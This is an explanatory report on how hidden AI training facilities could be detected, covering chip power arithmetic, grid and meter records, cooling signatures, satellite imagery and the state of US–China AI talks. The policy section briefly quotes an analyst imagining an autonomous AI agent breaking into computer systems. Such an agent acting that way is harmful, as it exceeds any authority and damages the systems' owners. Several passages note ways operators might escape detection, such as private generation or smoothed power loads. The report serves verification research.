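# Detecting Hidden AI Training Facilities: What Gives Them Away and How Compute Can Be Verified

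## What is a clandestine AI training facility, and who would look for one?

A clandestine AI training facility is a computing site whose existence, size or purpose someone hides from people who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of international AI agreements. If governments agreed to limit the size of the models anyone may train, or to tell one another about large training projects, each would worry that another was secretly breaking the agreement. How justified that worry is depends a good deal on what such a site physically consists of.

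### Training runs and the buildings that hold them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. A computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired output, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch. A training run is this process from start to finish. Training frontier models, the most capable models of the day, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

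The usual unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, and later runs have exceeded that. "Compute" is used loosely to mean either the capacity of the machines or the total number of operations a run performs.

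Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that trains models twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but it might reach only 40 percent of that in a real run, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years to complete 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a month.

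Ten thousand chips can share the work only if they exchange results constantly. Typically, each group of chips works out adjustments to the model from its own slice of the data, and all the groups must pool their adjustments before the next step begins. Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so chips hold different pieces of the model and pass intermediate results back and forth within each step. A chip does no useful work while it waits for a message. Developers gather their chips in one place mainly because cables inside a building carry far more data, with far less delay, than lines between cities. A set of AI chips networked to work on one task is called a cluster. Developers can also spread one run over several sites, but this makes it somewhat slower and more complex.

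The building around a cluster is a data center, and the chips take up little of its space. They sit in servers, which are mounted in racks connected by switches and optical cable. Storage systems hold the training data and checkpoints, the copies of the half-trained model that engineers save in case something fails. Transformers, batteries and backup generators stand outside the computer halls. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips turns into heat, so the site also needs pumps, chillers or cooling towers to remove it. The largest sites draw as much power as a city. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips as a physical industrial installation that also depends on a concentrated and brittle supply chain.

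A site would have to be large for anyone to look for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, which covers frontier training but excludes universities and most companies.

### What there is to hide, and from whom

An operator can keep outsiders from knowing that a data center exists. It can also disclose the site but understate how many chips are inside, or disclose both the building and the chips but hide what the chips are computing.

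Purpose is the hardest of these to judge from outside because the hardware looks much the same whatever it is doing. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To confirm that a training run stayed below some threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and which facilities do national-security work. A state with nothing illicit to hide therefore still has good reasons to keep inspectors out, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of illicit activity.

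It also matters who is hiding from whom, since the evidence about each relation is of very different quality.

Arms-control writers worry mainly about a state hiding a facility from its partners in an agreement. There are no known examples, and there could hardly be any, because no such agreement exists. All writing about this case is inference from physics, supply chains and older secret programs, mostly nuclear ones.

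A firm may also hide from a regulator or evade export controls, which restrict who may buy certain goods abroad. There is real evidence of this, mostly about smuggling. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions an American investigation, still unresolved in November 2026, into whether an executive in the chip business had smuggled them. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in other countries, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department moved on November 16 to restrict that too. A rented data center may be in plain view, so an evader would need to hide who the customer is. These export controls restrict who can obtain or use the chips, but they don't limit training. A smuggling case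 is therefore good evidence that chips can get past customs, but much weaker evidence that anyone could assemble thousands of them into a working cluster and keep it secret.

In the most ordinary case, a firm hides a facility from its rivals or from local residents. It may not want a competitor to learn how many chips it is installing, or a landowner to learn which wealthy company is buying the field next door. This commercial secrecy is usually lawful, and it is usually temporary because the company will soon want customers, permits and a grid connection.

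Most of the observed cases therefore involve commercial secrecy or smuggling, not secret training by a state. Generalizing from them could make a state's secret cluster seem either easier or harder to find than it would be. A government can classify a project, guard the site and punish people who talk, which a property developer cannot do. But foreign intelligence agencies would be among those looking for a government's cluster, while a property developer normally faces scrutiny from the local press.

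### Two violations, and two ways of being wrong

Wasil and colleagues distinguish two possible violations of a future agreement: unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. A training run might be unauthorized because it exceeds an agreed number of FLOP, lacks a required license, or uses restricted data or algorithms. A data center might exceed a limit on computing capacity or on the networking between chips.

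A forbidden training run and a forbidden data center can occur separately. A developer could carry out a forbidden run inside a data center that every inspector knows about, and a government could build a forbidden data center and use it for weather forecasts. Detecting the two requires different methods. A satellite may find a building but cannot count the FLOP in a training run, and Wasil and colleagues think that even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorized run.

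Baker and colleagues divide the problem somewhat differently, by what operators declare. A site or run is declared if its operator has reported it to the body that checks compliance. Verifiers would have to confirm that declared runs are what their operators claim, account for all the computing done in known data centers, and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. Finding a fully clandestine facility, one whose existence is secret, is part of the last task. That task is difficult because verifiers would have to show that no such facility exists anywhere in a country.

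No method will offer that proof, so methods should be judged by their error rates. Detection probability is the chance that a method flags a hidden facility when one exists. A false alarm occurs when the method flags a harmless site. Raising the detection probability tends to produce more false alarms. For example, an analyst who flags every warm, windowless building will miss very few hidden facilities but will also flag many warehouses.

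False alarms matter because harmless sites are so common. As an invented example, suppose that a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings and one of them conceals a cluster. A method with a detection probability of 90 percent will probably flag that building. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will produce about 50 false alarms, and the chance that any given flagged building is the real one will be less than 2 percent. The method is still useful because it cuts 1,000 candidates to about 50, but someone has to look at those 50 more closely, and their owners may object.

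How many inspections are enough is partly a political question, as a historical example from Daley shows. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments argued over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a technical measurement. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year excluded underground tests.

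Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to arrive early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Daley says more bluntly that a regime that discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model has provided information but no warning. If a run can finish in one to a few months, much of the useful time for detection falls before it begins, while builders are still putting up the site and installing equipment.

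### Where policy stands

As of early December 2026, no treaty requires anyone to detect such a facility, and no international limit on the size of training runs is in force. In August 2026, Daley discussed, as a hypothetical, a US–China rule that would require both countries to declare large runs. Nothing the two governments have announced since comes close to it.

In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά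 ΤΝ*). One analyst in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). These steps might build some trust, but none of them would oblige either country to disclose where its clusters are.

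The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that both favored at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

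The main instrument within the United States is the White House accord of September 2026, which six companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a first board-committee review of compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors can examine the models a company chooses to show them, but the accord doesn't make anyone responsible for searching the country for undisclosed clusters.

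Other governments have asked for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development altogether. These are only proposals for now, but a pause would make finding hidden facilities urgent, because every government that complied would want to know who had not.

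Intelligence agencies, export-control officials, journalists, independent researchers with commercial satellite images, and curious neighbors might all look for a secret training facility today. Under an agreement like the one Daley imagines, a technical secretariat run jointly by the parties would also look for one, by comparing records of chip use with chip inventories and asking for access when it found discrepancies.

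Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon such a body could do its work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that verifying rules on AI in data centers could become possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheater. An agreement made soon would have to rely at first on whistleblowers, interviews and what Wasil and colleagues call national technical means, meaning a state's own ways of observing another without its permission, such as satellite images and estimates of power use.

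## How much electricity and heat would it need, and who could notice?

A cluster's power demand depends fairly directly on the number and type of its chips, so anyone who learns one can estimate the other. A large cluster also needs so much power that someone, usually outside the data center, has to plan for it.

### From chips to megawatts

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the peak power of hundreds of AI clusters by multiplying four numbers. The first two are the number of chips and the maximum power each chip is designed to draw, which is 700 watts for an H100. The third, 2.03, accounts for the ordinary processors, network switches and storage around the AI chips. The fourth is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity entering a data center to the part that reaches the computing equipment. The rest of the electricity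 goes mainly to cooling and to losses in converting the current. The paper put the PUE of AI data centers at 1.10 in 2025. For one H100, the product is about 1.56 kilowatts (kW), more than twice the power of the chip alone.

Their largest example is Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In March 2025 it had 200,000 Nvidia chips, H100s and the closely related H200s, and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kW per chip. That is as much power as 250,000 American households use. The formula gives almost the same number, but this doesn't test the method, because the 300 MW is itself an estimate. A better test is to compare the formula's results with the power needs that some owners have reported for their clusters. The correlation is 0.97, but a high correlation is easy to get when clusters range from under one megawatt to hundreds, and the result for any single site could still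 be well off.

Other published figures suggest how large those errors might be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses the specifications of Nvidia's servers to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip. The research organization Epoch AI, in its *Methodology*, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment and a further 20 to 40 percent for the building, which would raise that estimate to roughly 1.8 to 2.1 kW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kW. A figure of 1.5 kW per chip is therefore reasonable, but it could be wrong by about a third in either direction.

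These are all peak figures, and average consumption is lower. For the supercomputers where Pilz and colleagues had both values, the peak was about 1.5 times the average during a benchmark test.

At 1.5 kW per chip, a facility with 500,000 H100e would need 750 MW. If its chips achieved 40 percent of their maximum speed, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. A facility with the same computing capacity will need less power in the future because chips are improving. Pilz and colleagues found that leading clusters' computing performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Four more years at that rate would cut the power needed by a factor of 3.2, from 750 MW to about 230 MW.

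This is an extrapolation, and the result is sensitive to the rate. The rate's 90 percent confidence interval is 1.25 to 1.43, which gives about 310 MW at the lower rate and 180 MW at the higher one. Scher and Thiergart cite a faster rate for chips alone, about 1.6-fold a year, and if whole facilities improved that quickly, the facility would need near 115 MW. Efficiency has tended to jump when a new generation of chips arrives, so a builder who could get only older chips would not follow the trend at all.

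The trace also depends heavily on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict limits on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table applies the same arithmetic to a run of about two months.

| Size of run | Capacity needed | Peak power at 2025 efficiency | Peak power four years later (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 500,000 H100e | 750 MW | 230 MW |
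| 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 H100e | 75 MW | 23 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 H100e | 7.5 MW | 2.3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 500 H100e | 0.75 MW | 0.23 MW |

Violating the loosest limit would take roughly as much power as a city uses, while violating the strictest would take less than many hospitals or factories use.

The largest known sites have already passed 750 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's figures count only the computing equipment, so they aren't comparable with the 300 MW for the first Colossus. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW in all and Colossus 2 about 1,320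 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

As chips become more efficient, a government that wanted to exceed a fixed compute limit could do so with a smaller power supply each year. If it wanted to match the most capable models being trained openly elsewhere, it would probably need a larger one. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the power needs of the leading clusters doubled roughly every year because companies added chips faster than the chips became more efficient.

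### Where the heat goes

A 750 MW facility turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so it has to shed about 750 MW of heat continuously or its chips will shut down. An operator can move the heat or spread it over a larger area, but can't avoid releasing it. Satellites with thermal cameras may be able to detect some of it.

One way to remove heat is an evaporative cooling tower, in which a fan blows air through warm water and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed 750 MW entirely by evaporation would lose about 310 kilograms of water a second, or 27,000 cubic meters a day. That would fill ten Olympic swimming pools, and a water authority would have to plan for it.

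Records of the cooling system can also indicate the size of a site. A permit document for Google's data center in Omaha lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons a minute. This is the rate at which water circulates through the cooling towers, and most of that water does not evaporate. The flow corresponds to about 210 MW of heat under standard engineering conversions, close to the value Epoch AI calculated independently from the size and number of the towers.

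Many data centers use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and consume little water. They usually need more electricity than evaporative cooling, so the evidence shows up more in the power company's records and less in the water authority's. A low water bill is therefore weak evidence that a building holds no cluster, but a very high one at a supposed warehouse would be worth explaining.

### What a power company would see

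An operator who wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to request them. The local utility and the regional grid operator need to know where the load will be, how large it will become and when it will start, because they may have to build a substation, reinforce transmission lines and find enough generation. These requests help investigators because they come early, often before the chips arrive. Some become public. For example, the American grid operator MISO reported new load announcements in 2024, and Epoch AI found that many of them were for large data centers.

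Regulators in the United States are now asking for more information, though for a different reason. Data centers can change their demand abruptly enough to endanger the rest of the grid. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data center demand on the network run by PJM, a large American grid operator, fell by about 3,000 MW within seconds in 2026. On May 4, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert of its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It covers existing and new computing loads, including those that bring their own generators.

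On July 16 the federal energy regulator, FERC, made part of this program compulsory. NERC must file mandatory standards by the end of 2026 and propose criteria for registering computing facilities, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Both NERC and PJM sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The threshold for registration might be 20 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is about 13,000 H100s, far smaller than a frontier cluster. The standards are meant to prevent blackouts, but investigators could also compare such a register with the loads that utilities serve and ask about any large load missing from it.

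Grid companies may supply a data center without being able to predict how its load will behave. NERC evaluated about 33,300 MW of operating data centers, and SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that existing grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that load would behave in a disturbance.

If an operator gives a false reason for the connection, the pattern of electricity use may still reveal the site. A data center draws roughly the same power around the clock, whereas an office building's demand rises in the morning and falls at night, so a utility can search its meter records for customers with high, flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten found that a utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but that many legitimate customers look similar, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and some large hospitals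 and universities. They cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

Smaller facilities are much harder to find. At 1 MW, the lookalikes include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100e on Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure, the load would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. Flat demand helps shorten a list of suspects when the hidden facility is large, but would mostly generate false alarms when it is small.

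Power records can also help at a known site. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which a verifier calculates how much electricity the declared chips should use and compares that figure with the meter reading. An unexplained surplus could mean undeclared chips. The calculation becomes difficult when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers, because the same power draw can then correspond to very different amounts of computing.

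### The rhythm of a training run

A training cluster's power demand is flat when averaged over an hour, but it can vary widely from second to second. Because the chips pause together to exchange results, their power use falls and rises with each training step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three patterns: brief dips during synchronization, bursts of calculation separated by short idle periods, and longer square waves in which demand stays high and then stays low. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, may produce smaller swings because fewer servers have to work in step.

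*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that swings in power demand repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. An H100 designed for 700 watts idles at about 100, so each chip's demand can change by 600 watts, or 667 including losses in the power supply. In an idealized cluster of 100,000 chips working in perfect unison, demand would therefore swing by 66.7 MW each cycle. Real chips would be less perfectly coordinated.

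Larger jumps occur when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts these at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. An official responsible for grid reliability in Texas has compared the resulting load to that of a steel mill. Steel mills are common and legal, so a jump alone would be weak evidence of AI training. A regular cycle of a few seconds that continued for weeks would be stronger evidence.

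This could be the most informative electrical sign, because it is evidence of what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. A meter that records consumption every fifteen minutes averages out the cycles, so an investigator would need a fast recorder on the line that feeds the site. NERC's alert calls for high-resolution recording of faults, which may put more such equipment in place.

The sign may also fade for innocent reasons. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a device that filters the swings at the server rack, using electronic components and a small energy store. They tested it on a 10 kW prototype, so its performance on a whole cluster remains to be shown. They designed it to protect transformers and generators, and a grid operator would welcome widespread use of such equipment. But the better it works, the less an observer can learn about the computing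 from the power line, and a smooth load would then be no reason for either suspicion or reassurance.

The research on these oscillations comes from engineers who want to keep grids stable. They generally know where the data center is and study how it will affect the grid. A verifier would have to start with a disturbance and trace it to an unknown source, possibly while other data centers on the same network were also causing disturbances.

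### Generating power on site

An operator can generate its own power instead of drawing it from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the main weakness of power monitoring, because no utility meter measures the electricity going to the chips. They add that the practice may become common as governments encourage data centers to generate their own power, in which case a private power plant would attract less attention.

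A facility that generates its own power avoids the records a grid connection creates, but it usually creates others. If gas turbines supplied the 750 MW facility at 40 percent efficiency, they would burn about 4 million cubic meters of gas a day, which a supplier would have to deliver, almost certainly by pipeline. The turbines' own heat would more than double what the site gives off. In many places they would also need air-pollution permits, and they might provoke disputes with neighbors. According to Epoch AI, even data centers that start on private power nearly always connect to the grid eventually.

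Nuclear power would be hard to detect because a reactor rarely needs fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and they conclude that substantial covert generation may be possible. A single plant of that size could not run the 750 MW facility, but it might run the 230 MW version that the efficiency trend suggests for four years later. Only a few governments could attempt this, and they would have to hide the reactor as well as the cluster.

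### When the state controls the grid

Connection requests, meter readings and gas contracts are strong evidence for anyone who can obtain them. A government looking for a company's undeclared cluster can order its utilities to hand them over. But a government that is hiding a cluster may own the utility, and even if it doesn't, it can classify the records and forbid the staff to discuss them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, and that this limits its use against an adversary.

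Foreign observers would have to get the data another way, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using espionage to obtain grid records, or devices that measure activity on the grid directly. Once an agency knows how much energy a site uses, it can estimate the computing done there. With H100s drawing 1.5 kW each and running at 40 percent of maximum speed, a gigawatt-hour supports roughly 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 1,000 gigawatt-hours. But the observer may not know which chips are inside or how intensively they are used. Chips made four years after the H100 would do about three times as much computing with the same energy, and chips used less intensively might do half as much. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

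Researchers have compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and used the discrepancy to argue that the official growth figures were exaggerated. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a government's energy data even when it would prefer they didn't, but finding a single building this way is harder. A facility that drew 750 MW all year would use 6.6 terawatt-hours. A large industrial country uses several thousand, so the facility would account for perhaps 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, which ordinary errors in national statistics could easily hide. To be useful, the data would have to be local, such as the flow through one substation, and a foreign government is least likely to have data that detailed.

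Monitoring electricity use therefore works well for a state policing its own companies, but much less well for states policing one another. An agreement could help by requiring each party to share records of large electrical loads, though inspectors would still have to decide whether to believe records from the government they were checking.

### The comparison with cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel to an AI data center. Miners run many specialized chips day and night, competing to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. Like AI data centers, their sites draw power steadily and must get rid of heat, and American regulators class both as "computational load". Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, and the largest sites reach 500 MW.

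Cryptocurrency mines mostly cause false alarms. In a power company's records, a 75 MW mine and a cluster of 50,000 H100s could look nearly identical over a day. Faster swings in power use might reveal a training run, because mining machines work independently and don't need to pause together. An operator could also plausibly claim that a hidden training cluster is a mine, so an inspector might eventually have to look at the machines.

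Cryptocurrency mines that operate despite a ban, or on stolen electricity, are an imperfect guide to how long hidden computing can last, because stealing electricity can itself expose a mine. A utility can detect theft by measuring the electricity that leaves a substation and subtracting what its customers' meters recorded. This works without knowing what the electricity is used for, but it would miss a state facility that had a meter and paid its bills.

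Mining and training also have different physical requirements. Mining machines need little internet bandwidth and hardly communicate with one another, so a miner can put a few in a shed, scatter the rest and move them all if the police come. A training cluster on the scale of the table's upper rows needs dense, fast networking and heavy cooling, which are slow to install and hard to move. Even if small mines stayed hidden for a long time, that would be weak evidence that a 750 MW building could, though it would be more relevant to training spread over many small sites.

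Researchers can also estimate how much cryptocurrency mining is happening worldwide. Bitcoin, for example, has a public record of every solved puzzle, and the rate and difficulty of the solutions can be used to estimate how much computing the whole network is doing. After a crackdown, researchers can at least check whether the worldwide total has fallen. AI training leaves no such public record, so investigators who found hidden clusters would have no independent estimate of how many they had missed.

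## What can satellites find, and what do they miss?

A government can withhold its power companies' records, but it can't easily stop other countries from photographing its territory from orbit. Satellite images are therefore among the few kinds of evidence that one state can gather about another without its help, and private researchers now use them too. The images work well for measuring a data center whose location is already known, but finding one that nobody has mentioned is much harder.

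### Reading an image from above

Most commercial satellite images are electro-optical, meaning that a sensor records sunlight reflected from the ground, as an ordinary camera does. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of ten meters, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. That is enough to show that someone has cleared a field or put a roof on a large building. To identify the equipment around the building, an analyst needs pixels of 50 centimeters or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A cooling fan 5.5 meters across would be smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but would span 11 pixels in a 50-centimeter image.

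A data center's main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white to reflect sunlight. Many warehouses fit that description, so analysts look at what surrounds the building. Trucks and loading docks suggest a warehouse. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, where transformers change the voltage of power from the grid.

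An American substation usually looks like an open gray lot with boxes and steel frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building, with little more than the cables showing. Backup generators are plain rectangular boxes without fans on top, set in evenly spaced rows along the hall. Cooling towers have large round fans in rectangular clusters. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air across coils of refrigerant, are boxes with a grid of much smaller fans, which an analyst can usually make out only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers are normally indoors, out of satellite view.

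These patterns have exceptions. A substation beside a hall may supply the factory next door. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack produces more heat.

Images taken during construction can reveal things that the roof later covers. For example, the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks. Old images are also easier to get than new ones, so an analyst who receives a tip about a finished building can often find images of its construction.

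### From fans to megawatts

Because a data center has to remove nearly all of its electricity as heat, its cooling equipment gives a rough measure of its power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas then give the power:

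IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead corrects for other sources of heat, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the power usage effectiveness at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

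The earlier estimate of about 210 MW of cooling at Google's Omaha site was based on seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Cooling capacity should lie between the power drawn by the computing equipment and the site's total power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the equipment would draw between 175 and 210 MW.

The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate, but the errors have been smaller in practice. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates where those were available. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using that reference data, so the comparison is a weaker test than one on new sites would be.

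The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A smaller error, such as 50 percent, might have gone unnoticed.

Documents help catch such errors. Data centers usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, which list the number of generators and the power each can supply. Operators often size the backup supply to match the site's peak demand, though less often at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including its own models, that put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. An analyst studying a secret site would probably have fewer documents and have to accept a wider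 range.

### Announcements compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists tested this kind of analysis on two sites. The first was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports that claim, because it shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the strip was the beginning of a road. An image from May 3, more than five months before the announcement, already shows fenced construction yards and storage units, but they could have belonged to almost any building project.

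Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. Thin metal supports that might be these structures were only nearing completion in an image from August 22. The company may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Anyone relying on the original announcement would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

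The second site was xAI's original Colossus cluster in Memphis. An image from October 19, 2025 shows the hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and, unusually, both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In July 2024, the local utility had published an annotated satellite image that gave one substation a capacity of 8 MW and a planned one 150 MW. The third substation looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it added another 150 MW. This broadly agrees with the utility's May 2025 statement that xAI was already receiving 150 MW through the first two substations and had requested 150 MW more. Estimating the site's power capacity from cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range, about 200 to 500 MW. The clearest conflict with official documents was that photographs taken from an aircraft showed more gas turbines than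 the permits allowed.

Satellite images of xAI's second Memphis site also didn't match the company's claims for a while. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 MW. Both figures may have been right at the time, because xAI was still adding equipment, so any estimate from an image needs a date.

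In these cases the companies exaggerated their progress, whereas the operator of a secret facility would want to understate it or say nothing. The images would be just as useful for exposing an understatement, if the analyst knew where to look.

Researchers can also follow a known site in a less open country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia, where land clearing began in October 2023. In an image from March 5, 2026, water vapor seems to hang above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had no visible vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May 12, cars were parked outside Building 4 and some of its fans had colored fringes around them. Many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so moving objects leave colored fringes, which meant those fans were turning.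 With another building in operation by August, Epoch AI estimated the campus at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e.

This did not require Chinese officials to let anyone onto the campus. But the campus was not a secret, since construction had begun with an official ceremony and Huawei had disclosed some details.

### What a photograph leaves out

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from above. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips, but replies that they can still confirm which infrastructure exists and how far construction has progressed, and support broad estimates of capacity.

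The disagreement is partly about what to expect from an image. Epoch AI's later results favor the more optimistic view on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. But the number of fans indicates how much heat a site could remove, not how much it produces on a given day.

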